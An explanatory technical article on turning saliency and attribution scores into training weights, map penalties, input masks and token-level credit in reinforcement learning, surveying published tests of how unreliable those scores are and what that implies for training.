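# Saliency Scores as Training Weights: What Happens to Their Known Unreliability

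## How attribution scores enter a training objective

A saliency method gives each part of a model's input an attribution score for how much it mattered to the output. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels, and the scores together form a saliency map, usually viewed as a heat map. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words and word fragments. Attribution scores were originally meant for inspecting finished models. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

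The idea of training on attribution scores goes back to at least 2013, when Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman computed saliency maps for a large image network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* and closed with a plan to build the maps into "learning formulations". Many training pipelines now do something similar. But part of a score may be an artifact, a systematic component that comes from the method, the architecture or the position of the input part rather than from that part's real influence. A person reading a heat map may discount an artifact, but training uses the score as it is. Whether training amplifies the artifact, averages it out or makes it irrelevant depends a good deal on where the score enters the objective.

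### A loss, a gradient step and a saliency map

Training needs a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and a rule for lowering it. Suppose a model's output is f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with parameters θ₁ = 0.5 and θ₂ = 1 and inputs x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, so that f = 3. If the right answer is 4, the squared-error loss ½(f − 4)² is 0.5, and its derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are −4 and −1. A gradient step multiplies each derivative by a small step size and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.05, the parameters become 0.7 and 1.05, the output rises to 3.85, and the loss falls to about 0.01.

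A training weight is a number that multiplies the loss of one example, token or pixel. On this example, a weight of 0 would have cancelled the step, while a weight of 2 would have doubled it and moved the output past the target, to 4.7.

The simplest saliency map also consists of derivatives, but of the output with respect to the inputs. In the original model these are 0.5 and 1, so the second input looks twice as important as the first. Yet setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting the second to zero lowers it by only 1. Neither ranking is a mistake, since they measure different things. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the derivative a local attribution, which describes how the output responds to a tiny change, and the effect of removal a global one, which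 describes what the input contributed. Anyone who turns scores into training weights has to choose between them, and here the choice reverses the ranking even when the scores contain no artifacts.

### How the main methods compute a score

Write S(x) for the output under study, such as the score of the class "dog" or the log-probability of an answer, and aᵢ for the attribution score of input part i. The input gradient is

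aᵢ = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Simonyan and colleagues justify using these derivatives as saliency scores by approximating the network near one image with a linear function, whose coefficients are the derivatives. They take the absolute value of each derivative and, for a colour image, keep the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. One backward pass, which computes derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input, yields the scores of all pixels at once. The method therefore takes little computation, which matters in training because a pipeline may need new scores at every step.

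Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the input itself:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

This is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. In the linear example it gives 2 and 1, which are exactly the measured drops. In a nonlinear network it can fail badly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates one such failure, called saturation, with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2, setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the derivative is zero, so its product with the input is also zero.

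Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight path from a reference point x′, an input that stands for "nothing here":

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the scores sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 model calls per input, and its scores depend on the reference point. If the reference is a black image, a black pixel scores zero regardless of its contribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Wang and colleagues note that the method therefore misses the bodies of black objects.

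Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every unit whose input z was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block the signal wherever it is itself negative:

R_below = R_above · 1[z > 0] · 1[R_above > 0]

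Here R is the signal passed backwards, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The maps are sharp, but, as Springenberg and colleagues say, they are not a true gradient of anything. The method also discards the signals that would show evidence against the class.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work at the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of at the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids Aᵏ, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the class score over each grid's Z cells, and uses the averages αₖ to combine the grids:

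αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂S/∂Aᵏ (summed over the cells), map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The final ReLU keeps only regions that contribute positively to the class score. The map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the two standard networks for which Selvaraju and colleagues give a size.

Perturbation does without derivatives. It replaces one part of the input with some neutral value r and records the change:

aᵢ = S(x) − S(x with xᵢ replaced by r)

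Zeiler and Fregus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did the same for text, erasing a word and recording the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. A word's score is negative when erasing it makes the correct label more likely. In a negative review that calls a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", "revelatory" scores −0.90. Perturbation methods like these need a separate forward pass for each part they remove, and Ancona and colleagues note that the results depend strongly on how many parts are removed together.

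They also prove that gradient × input, integrated gradients and one-at-a-time removal can predict the effect of removing every possible group of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. Refining these formulas can't remove this limit, because one number per input can't represent interactions between inputs. Faithfulness, the match between scores and the measured effect of changing the input, therefore always depends on the kind of change. Tests on trained models have found worse failures, and for some methods much worse.

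### Weighting the loss, penalizing the map, masking the input

The most direct use multiplies the loss ℓₜ of each of T tokens (or pixels, or examples) by a weight made from its score:

L = (1/T) Σₜ wₜℓₜ, with wₜ = h(aₜ)

Raw scores can be negative and have no natural scale, so the function h has to clip them, take their absolute values or normalize them. With absolute values, "revelatory" would receive a large weight because it misled the model. In a language model, a token is a target when the model writes it and an input for everything that comes after. The score usually measures the token's role as an input, but the weight acts on it as a target, so even a perfectly faithful score doesn't guarantee that extra training on that token helps.

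A penalty on the map makes the scores themselves something to optimize. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form, which in the notation used here is

L = L_task + λ · D(a(x), a*)

where a* is the map someone wants, D measures the distance to it and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In image work a* is often an outline of the object. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) applies the scheme to text and takes the squared difference between a classifier's integrated gradients and scores from outside. Here an artifact does not distort a weight. It sits inside the quantity that training pushes around, so the optimizer may satisfy the penalty by changing the artifact and leave the model's reliance on the input as it was.

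Masking uses the scores to decide which parts of the input the model sees:

L = L_task(m ⊙ x, y), with mᵢ = 1 if aᵢ > τ and 0 otherwise

The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, and τ is a threshold. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) describes a variant that masks the inputs with low gradients and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for any difference between the model's outputs on the full and masked inputs. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) instead uses its maps to find the image regions whose removal pushes the model toward a wrong class, then trains the model on the altered images. Because of the threshold, a distortion that moves no score across τ has no effect, while a slightly larger one can remove a pixel entirely.

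### Dividing up a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response and receives a reward, such as 1 if a checker accepts its answer to a math problem and 0 if not. The advantage is how much better a response scored than the average response to the same prompt. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Subtracting the average makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction.

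Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates that average from a group of G responses to the same prompt. Response i, with reward Rᵢ, gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

and training maximizes

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ min(ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The ratio ρᵢₜ compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that sampled it, and clipping limits how far one batch can move this ratio. The last term keeps the model π close to a reference model π_ref, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart their probability distributions are. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

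Every token of a response shares the same Aᵢ. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem and spells out the consequence: if one step in the middle made the answer right, the preamble and the filler receive as much reinforcement as that step. Reasoning responses can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so there is a lot to share out. Attribution scores offer a way to do it:

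Aᵢₜ = wᵢₜ · Aᵢ, with the weights of a response averaging 1

Because the condition on the average keeps the total credit fixed, one inflated score takes credit away from all the other tokens. Suppose four tokens deserve equal weight and an artifact triples the score of the first. After normalization, the weights are 2, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.67 instead of 1 each. Schemes also differ in how they map scores to weights. Most give more credit to tokens with higher scores, but *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) gives smaller weights to the tokens to which the outcome is more sensitive, so the same inflated score would lower a token's weight.

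An unreliable token weight does no damage when the advantage it multiplies is zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, point out that this is the case for every token in a group whose attempts are all right or all wrong. They put the share of such groups at 44% on a large set of mathematics problems with a group size of eight.

"Credit" is a loose term that can refer to different quantities. A token can predict success, for example, without having caused it. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) counts 56 methods for assigning credit in the reinforcement learning of language models, many of which don't use saliency scores, and warns against treating predictive value, information gain and causal contribution as one quantity.

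Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train on pairs of responses to a prompt x, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, with the loss

L = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression in the outer brackets is the margin by which the model, relative to the reference, favours the preferred response. The gradient carries a built-in weight for each pair: 0.5 when the margin is zero, about 0.12 when it is 2, and close to 1 when the model has the pair badly in the wrong order. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, attribution weights can multiply the terms of that sum. They then sit inside σ. A distorted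 token weight changes the margin, and through the margin it changes how strongly the whole pair trains.

*DeepSeekMath* writes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as one update, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's log-probability gradient. Plain fine-tuning sets that coefficient to 1. Using attribution scores to weight the loss or divide a reward among tokens changes the coefficient. Penalties on attribution maps and masks don't fit this scheme, because penalties change what the loss measures and masks change the model's input.

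### Who computes the score, and whether training can change it

Attribution scores can come from a frozen scorer, whose parameters stay fixed throughout training, or from a live scorer, which is the model being trained. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes gradients from a frozen reward model. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses a live scorer, replacing a token with padding and measuring how far the current model's answer distribution moves. A frozen scorer gives the same token in the same context the same error every time. Training cannot amplify that error through the scorer, but it cannot correct it either, and the scores may describe the trained model less well as it changes. A live scorer's scores change with the model, so an artifact can fade,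 or it can enter a loop in which a token gets extra weight, the model comes to depend on it more, and its next score is higher.

With a live scorer there is a second choice. The weight wₜ depends on the parameters, so the full derivative of the weighted loss has two parts:

∇(wₜℓₜ) = wₜ∇ℓₜ + ℓₜ∇wₜ

A stop-gradient treats wₜ as a constant, which removes the gradient through wₜ. An artifact in the score then only rescales the ordinary update for that token. Without the stop-gradient, the optimizer can also lower the total loss by shrinking the weights of high-loss tokens, even if it predicts none of them better. Optimizing the scores themselves is unavoidable when the objective penalizes the model's own saliency map, because a stop-gradient there would turn the penalty into a constant with no effect on training.

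### Three meanings of "amplify"

The claim that training amplifies saliency artifacts can mean that saliency maps from later checkpoints show more of an artifact than maps from earlier ones. This cannot happen with a frozen scorer and a fixed dataset, because the scores never change. In reinforcement learning, it can happen indirectly even with a frozen scorer, because the model may start to write more of the tokens whose scores are too high.

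It can also mean that the effect grows in the model's behavior, so that the model comes to rely on part of the input because the scores overrated it. Showing this requires changing the input and measuring how the model responds, which a saliency map alone cannot do. Dembinsky and colleagues trained classifiers on clothing images with planted shortcuts, such as a colored square that predicted the label. Penalties on the map raised the measured share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images altered using the known object outlines raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A worse map is therefore weak evidence of worse behavior, since a map can improve greatly while behavior barely changes.

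It can also mean that the final model performs worse, though whether it does depends on the test. In the same experiments, several objectives raised accuracy on images with a randomly assigned shortcut but lowered it on images where the shortcut still predicted the label. A model that has stopped using the colored square makes more mistakes on the second kind of image.

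## What tests on finished models show about saliency scores

Most of the evidence for artifacts in saliency scores comes from trained models. Some tests check that the scores change when something that should affect them is altered, such as the model's parameters. Others check that the scores stay the same when something irrelevant is altered, such as how the pixels are encoded. Every common method has some weakness under tests like these, but the best-known negative result, on guided backpropagation, is disputed.

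### Randomizing the parameters and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that a map can't explain a model if it looks the same after the model has lost everything it learned. In their parameter test, they replaced the weights of a trained network's top layer with random numbers, then did the same to each lower layer in turn, down to the input. After each step, they computed a new map and compared it with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large photo classifier. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact.

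In their label test, they shuffled the training labels to break the link between images and labels, then trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. If its saliency maps resemble those of a network with the same architecture trained on the true labels, the maps don't reflect what the second network learned about the labels.

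They measured similarity in four ways. The first two used Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two maps agree in ranking the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth correlates the directions of their edges. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

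Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. Its maps did not change under the parameter test on any architecture or dataset, even when every learned weight had been randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed. On a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map with trained weights as with random ones. Training on shuffled labels changed its maps somewhat, but they still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the class.

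For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation for signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For absolute values it stayed high, as did SSIM and the edge measure, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

A small example shows how this can happen. Multiplying the input (0, 0, 5, 1) element by element by two unrelated gradients, (1, −2, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, −2, 1), gives (0, 0, 5, −1) and (0, 0, −10, 1). By absolute value, both products rank the third input first, the fourth second and the other two last, but with signs the two rankings are opposites. The agreement in absolute value comes from the shared input. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying real images by random vectors, and concluded that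 the input dominates the product, especially when much of the input is zero.

For these two methods, a pipeline that takes the absolute values of scores to use as training weights discards the sign, the part of the score that responded most clearly to the model.

Architecture alone can also produce a plausible map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel gets the same score. At an edge the set of active units changes, and so does the score. A random filter therefore gives a map of edges, much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no model or training data.

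### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of task confounds the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit. A good map of a trained model should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too, so the two maps can agree even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld wrote the effect of the model on the map of an image x as an average over tasks t:

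Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map, not the class score, Mₜ is a model trained on task t, and M′ is a random model. The original test uses only natural tasks, where the difference in the brackets may be small for reasons unrelated to the method.

So they built tasks in which the right map is known and differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, half of the digits were missing their bottom half, and the model had to detect which. In another, each image joined two photographs, say an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network on such pairs to a test accuracy of about 77%. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random network covered both halves. Plain input gradients behaved the same way. The evidence consists of example maps rather than similarity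 statistics, but it is enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps don't depend on the model. It doesn't show that the method is safe for training, because many image datasets consist of photographs with one centred object, and on those the image may still determine most of a guided backpropagation map.

The outcome also depends on the architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and smoothed versions of both to three object detectors. They rated by eye how much the maps changed under randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 because their maps showed a checkerboard pattern that remained after randomization. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided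 backpropagation returns the unmodified gradient there. The ratings are subjective and based on only 15 detections, but they show that the same method can pass on one network and fail on another.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticized the randomization test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They compared it with an occlusion test on 1,000 photographs. For the occlusion test, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches and recorded how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the input gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which is the reverse of the randomization result. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses fixed rules to redistribute the output score back through the network layer by layer.

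Part of the explanation is noise. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

[(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ stands for a mean, σ² for a variance, σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the second factor tiny. Low similarity counts as success in the randomization test, so a method that returned random numbers would do extremely well. Gradients of deep ReLU networks do resemble noise, and some of their apparent sensitivity to the model may be just that.

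Randomizing layers can also leave much of the model's behavior unchanged. If some activations in an intact lower layer are ten times as large as others, they will probably still dominate after the layers above are randomized. If both groups have equally many activations and the large ones have a positive total, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that the small ones outweigh them with a probability of about 3%. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals around a layer, randomizing that layer may change the outputs little. A faithful map should then stay similar too.

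These are good arguments against ranking methods by how much their maps change, and Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization has any effect. Their replacement, an occlusion test, is less convincing because blurring removes mostly edges and texture, so a map of edges might do well regardless of what the model has learned. Binder and some coauthors also designed LRP, one of the better-performing methods.

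Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise no longer passes for sensitivity. The largest SSIM gap between methods shrank, but only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops similarity altogether. It measures the entropy ξ of the distribution of scores, a measure of how complex the map is, and computes the relative increase after full randomization:

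q = [ξ(randomized) − ξ(original)] / ξ(original)

A map that depends on the model should become more random when the model does. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the input gradient. All methods responded to randomization to some degree, but none ranked best in every setting, and in some settings purely random scores ranked above Grad-CAM by a small margin. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The revised versions did slightly better than the original, scoring between 0.53 and 0.74 compared with 0.52 to 0.69.

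Guided backpropagation thus responds to the model, though very weakly on some tasks and architectures, and nobody has a reliable scale for how weakly. Failing a randomization test is a reason to distrust the saliency scores on that task and architecture. Passing is little evidence that the scores are reliable, because noise passes too. Experiments that train on guided backpropagation maps test more directly whether the scores are useful for training.

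### Shifting the input without changing the function

The artifacts in the next test need no statistics to establish, because they follow from algebra. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same constant vector m to every input and correct the first layer for it. A first-layer unit computes z = wᵀx + b. Give it x + m instead of x, and replace its bias b with b − wᵀm:

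wᵀ(x + m) + b − wᵀm = wᵀx + b

Every unit receives the same value as before, so the two networks make identical predictions on corresponding inputs. They also have the same weights and input gradients. Only the encoding has changed, as when one program stores black as 0 and another stores it as −1. Kindermans and colleagues use the term "input invariance" for the requirement that such a change should not change the scores.

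The input gradient and guided backpropagation meet it here, since they depend on the weights and on which units are active. Gradient × input does not. Its score becomes

(xᵢ + mᵢ) · ∂S/∂xᵢ = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ + mᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

and the last term comes purely from the encoding. Take the linear model 0.5x₁ + x₂ at the input (4, 1), where gradient × input gives scores of 2 and 1. Subtract 1 from both inputs and add a bias of 1.5. The output is still 3, but the scores are now 1.5 and 0. As a training weight, the second input's score has gone from half of the first one's to nothing.

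Kindermans and colleagues confirmed this on a handwritten-digit classifier with 98.3% accuracy by shifting its input pixels from the range [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. The gradient × input maps changed. The integrated gradients maps changed when the reference point was the zero vector in both encodings, but not when it was the black image in both. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input, a popular way to make them look cleaner, did not change which methods failed.

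One can object that the zero vector is a black image in the first encoding and a white one in the second, so scores that compare a digit with zero can differ without either being wrong. This seems right for integrated gradients. If the reference point shifts with the data, the difference (x + m) − (x′ + m) is still x − x′ and all the gradients along the path are the same, so the scores don't change. The practical danger is that someone changes the preprocessing and forgets to change the reference point. Gradient × input has no explicit reference point to change. It implicitly compares the input with zero, whatever zero represents in the data, so only a fixed normalization prevents the problem.

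Kindermans and colleagues also used the effect to plant a picture in a map. To make gradient × input return a chosen map ŝ for a particular image, one solves (x + m) · ∂S/∂x = ŝ for the shift:

m = ŝ / (∂S/∂x) − x

With a hand-drawn cat as ŝ, and m clipped to ±0.3 to keep the digit visible, gradient × input produced a recognizable cat as its explanation of the digit. Integrated gradients did too, with either a black or a zero reference point. The example was constructed deliberately, and ordinary preprocessing won't produce a cat. But the paper adds that a person would notice the cat in an image and probably miss the equivalent in audio or text.

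### Saturation and the choice of reference point

The function that Sundararajan and colleagues use to illustrate saturation is a tiny ReLU network:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 2, on the flat part, the input gradient and gradient × input are both 0, although the output has risen from 0 to 1. Guided backpropagation also gives 0, because the network's one ReLU receives −1 and is inactive. Adebayo and colleagues remark that multiplying the gradient by the input can address saturation, but it can't here, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) also points out.

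Integrated gradients recovers the full change of 1 only if the path starts in the right place, such as x′ = 0. The score is 0.5 if the path starts at x′ = 0.5, and 0, the same as the gradient, if it starts at any point at or above 1. All of these scores satisfy completeness, so completeness can't be used to choose between them, but it can be used to detect a crude approximation. On the path from 0, averaging five evenly spaced gradients at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives a score of 2 · 0.4 = 0.8, while the exact score is 1. A pipeline could catch this error by comparing the sum of the scores with the measured difference in output.

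Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the reference point for images and an all-zero embedding for text, where an embedding is the vector that stands for a token inside the model. They recommend checking that the model's output at the reference point is close to zero. Language-model pipelines that replace tokens with padding are also choosing a reference point. Padding or a zero vector represents missing input only if the model treats it that way.

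When a function has more than one input, scoring methods can disagree even if they use the same reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Integrated gradients follows the straight path between the two points, where x₁ is always the smaller input, so it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from the economics of cost sharing, changes the inputs one at a time and averages over all orders. Whichever input changes last gets the credit, so each receives ½. Removing one input at a time gives each a score of 1, because setting either to zero brings the minimum to zero.

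Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the first two answers somewhat subjective. That may be tolerable for someone reading a saliency map. But when the scores divide a reward between two tokens, the choice decides whether one token gets all of it or both get equal shares. No test on the model can settle that choice, because all three answers describe the function correctly.

### Equal probabilities with different gradients

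A classifier, or a language model choosing its next token, first computes one number per option, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. The factor exp(g(x)) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

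exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = pᵢ

Adding the same function g to every logit leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged for every input. But it changes the gradient of each logit from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and since g can be any differentiable function, that gradient can be anything.

Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes with logits f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = 0. The second input has no influence, and the gradient of f₁ is (1, 0). Adding 5x₂ to both logits leaves the class probabilities unchanged, but the gradient of f₁ becomes (1, 5), which makes x₂ look five times as important as x₁, the only input that affects the probabilities. Ordinary training with a cross-entropy loss doesn't directly correct this, because the loss depends only on the probabilities.

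Srinivas and Fleuret show that gradients of the loss, or equivalently of the log-probability, escape this problem:

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient adds it once to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, once to the sum, so the two cancel. But as pᵢ approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇fᵢ and the whole gradient vanishes. In the two-class example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − p₁, which is about 0.0009 at x₁ = 7, even though x₁ alone decides the prediction. Using log-probabilities instead of logits thus removes the arbitrary term but makes the gradient saturate for the most confident predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily dominate the gradient for such inputs. The difference between two logits, f₁ − f₂, has neither problem in this example, but with many options the scores depend on which alternative one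 picks.

Gradients of the loss can also be unreliable. Adding ε sin(mx) to the loss, with ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change each derivative by as much as 10. Two practically equivalent models can therefore have very different gradients.

These results show what could happen, but the gradients of real networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest this is because a classifier's logits can be read as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and the logit gradient describes that model rather than the decision between classes. They trained versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, with penalties that made the implicit model better or worse. They then removed the pixels with the lowest scores and recorded accuracy. Gradients from the networks with a better implicit model were the best at finding pixels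 that didn't matter. They were better at this than the original network's own gradients, even when the pixels were removed from the original network's input. The improved network was less accurate than the original (72.2% against 78.0%), so a model can have more informative gradients but make worse predictions.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the logit shift on VGG19, a standard network for photographs. After the alteration, heat maps computed from logits pointed to the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those computed from probabilities did not change. That failure requires a deliberate alteration, but the choice between logits and probabilities also matters in ordinary use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants triggers in models so that it is clear where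 a correct map should point, and finds that the results of gradient methods vary considerably between logits and probabilities. Gradient methods and integrated gradients both located the trigger better with logits. The theoretical objection to logits is sound, but avoiding them does not always improve the maps.

### Measurements in large language models

Gradients suit text less well than images because a word can't be changed by an infinitesimal amount. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes gradient × input as an approximation of a token's influence under such a change. Faithfulness tests instead delete, mask or replace whole tokens and check whether the output changes as the scores predict.

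*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studies cases where language models went wrong on realistic benchmarks. It scores the input tokens for their effect on the choice between the token in question and an alternative. Perturbing the input according to gradient scores fixed 58 of 60 randomly selected failures (96.7%) from instruction following, programming, mathematics and agent tasks. Using either of two versions of LRP instead fixed all 60, a difference that could easily be chance. The gradient scores also spread importance over more tokens. In one case, a choice between a comma and the word "and", they were worse at picking out the constraint that governed the decision. Gradient scores in large models evidently carry real information, but probably less than the best alternatives.

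*DMDIntel* (2026) reports a different weakness in integrated gradients. Masking the tokens the method scored highest sharply reduced accuracy on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, so its scores were faithful by the usual standard. But the top scores went to a narrow set of explicit slurs and similar keywords, and the method missed tokens whose importance depended on context. Because this kind of test masks only the top few tokens, a method can pass it while scoring nearly all the others close to zero. That is a problem for training weights, which use the score of every token.

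Some recent methods reportedly produce more faithful scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes, and reports the highest scores on all five metrics of an extended evaluation. Like many such results, this one comes from the method's own developers. Two metrics in its main evaluation, called "soft" metrics, keep or remove each token with a probability that depends on its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger scores on average keeps more of the text, and can look better for that reason alone. If two methods rank the tokens identically, but one gives an average score of 0.8 and the other 0.2, the first keeps about four times as many tokens. However, HETA also led in tests that retrain the model after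 removing the top-scoring inputs.

The way a test removes text can also create artifacts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which compares gradient methods with others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, avoids cutting sentences off just before the target token because such cuts distort the measured effect. Tests like these can rank methods for one model, one task and one way of removing tokens, but they don't yet provide a general error rate for a training weight.

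### Faults, affected methods and tests

The table covers the faults that a check on a finished model can reveal.

| Fault | Methods affected | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The map reflects the image or the architecture more than what the model learned | Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM on some tasks and networks; absolute values of gradient × input and integrated gradients | Randomize the parameters or shuffle the training labels, and compare maps with and without signs |
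| Noise passes for sensitivity to the model | Input gradient, gradient × input, and to a lesser degree integrated gradients | Include purely random scores as a control, and average maps over noisy copies of the input |
| Scores change with the encoding of the input | Gradient × input; integrated gradients if the reference point doesn't move with the data | Add a constant to all inputs, correct the first-layer bias and recompute |
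| Scores depend on what counts as "nothing here" | Integrated gradients, perturbation | Recompute with several plausible reference points |
| An input that mattered scores near zero because the output has levelled off | Input gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation; integrated gradients if the reference point is also on the flat part | Replace the input and compare the measured change with the score |
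| Scores change although all probabilities stay the same | Any method applied to a single logit, including Grad-CAM and perturbation | Add the same function of the input to all logits and recompute |
| A few obvious keywords take nearly all the importance | Integrated gradients on hate speech | Check how many of the known relevant tokens score highly, in addition to masking the top few |

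## Theory: how an error in a weight passes into the parameter update

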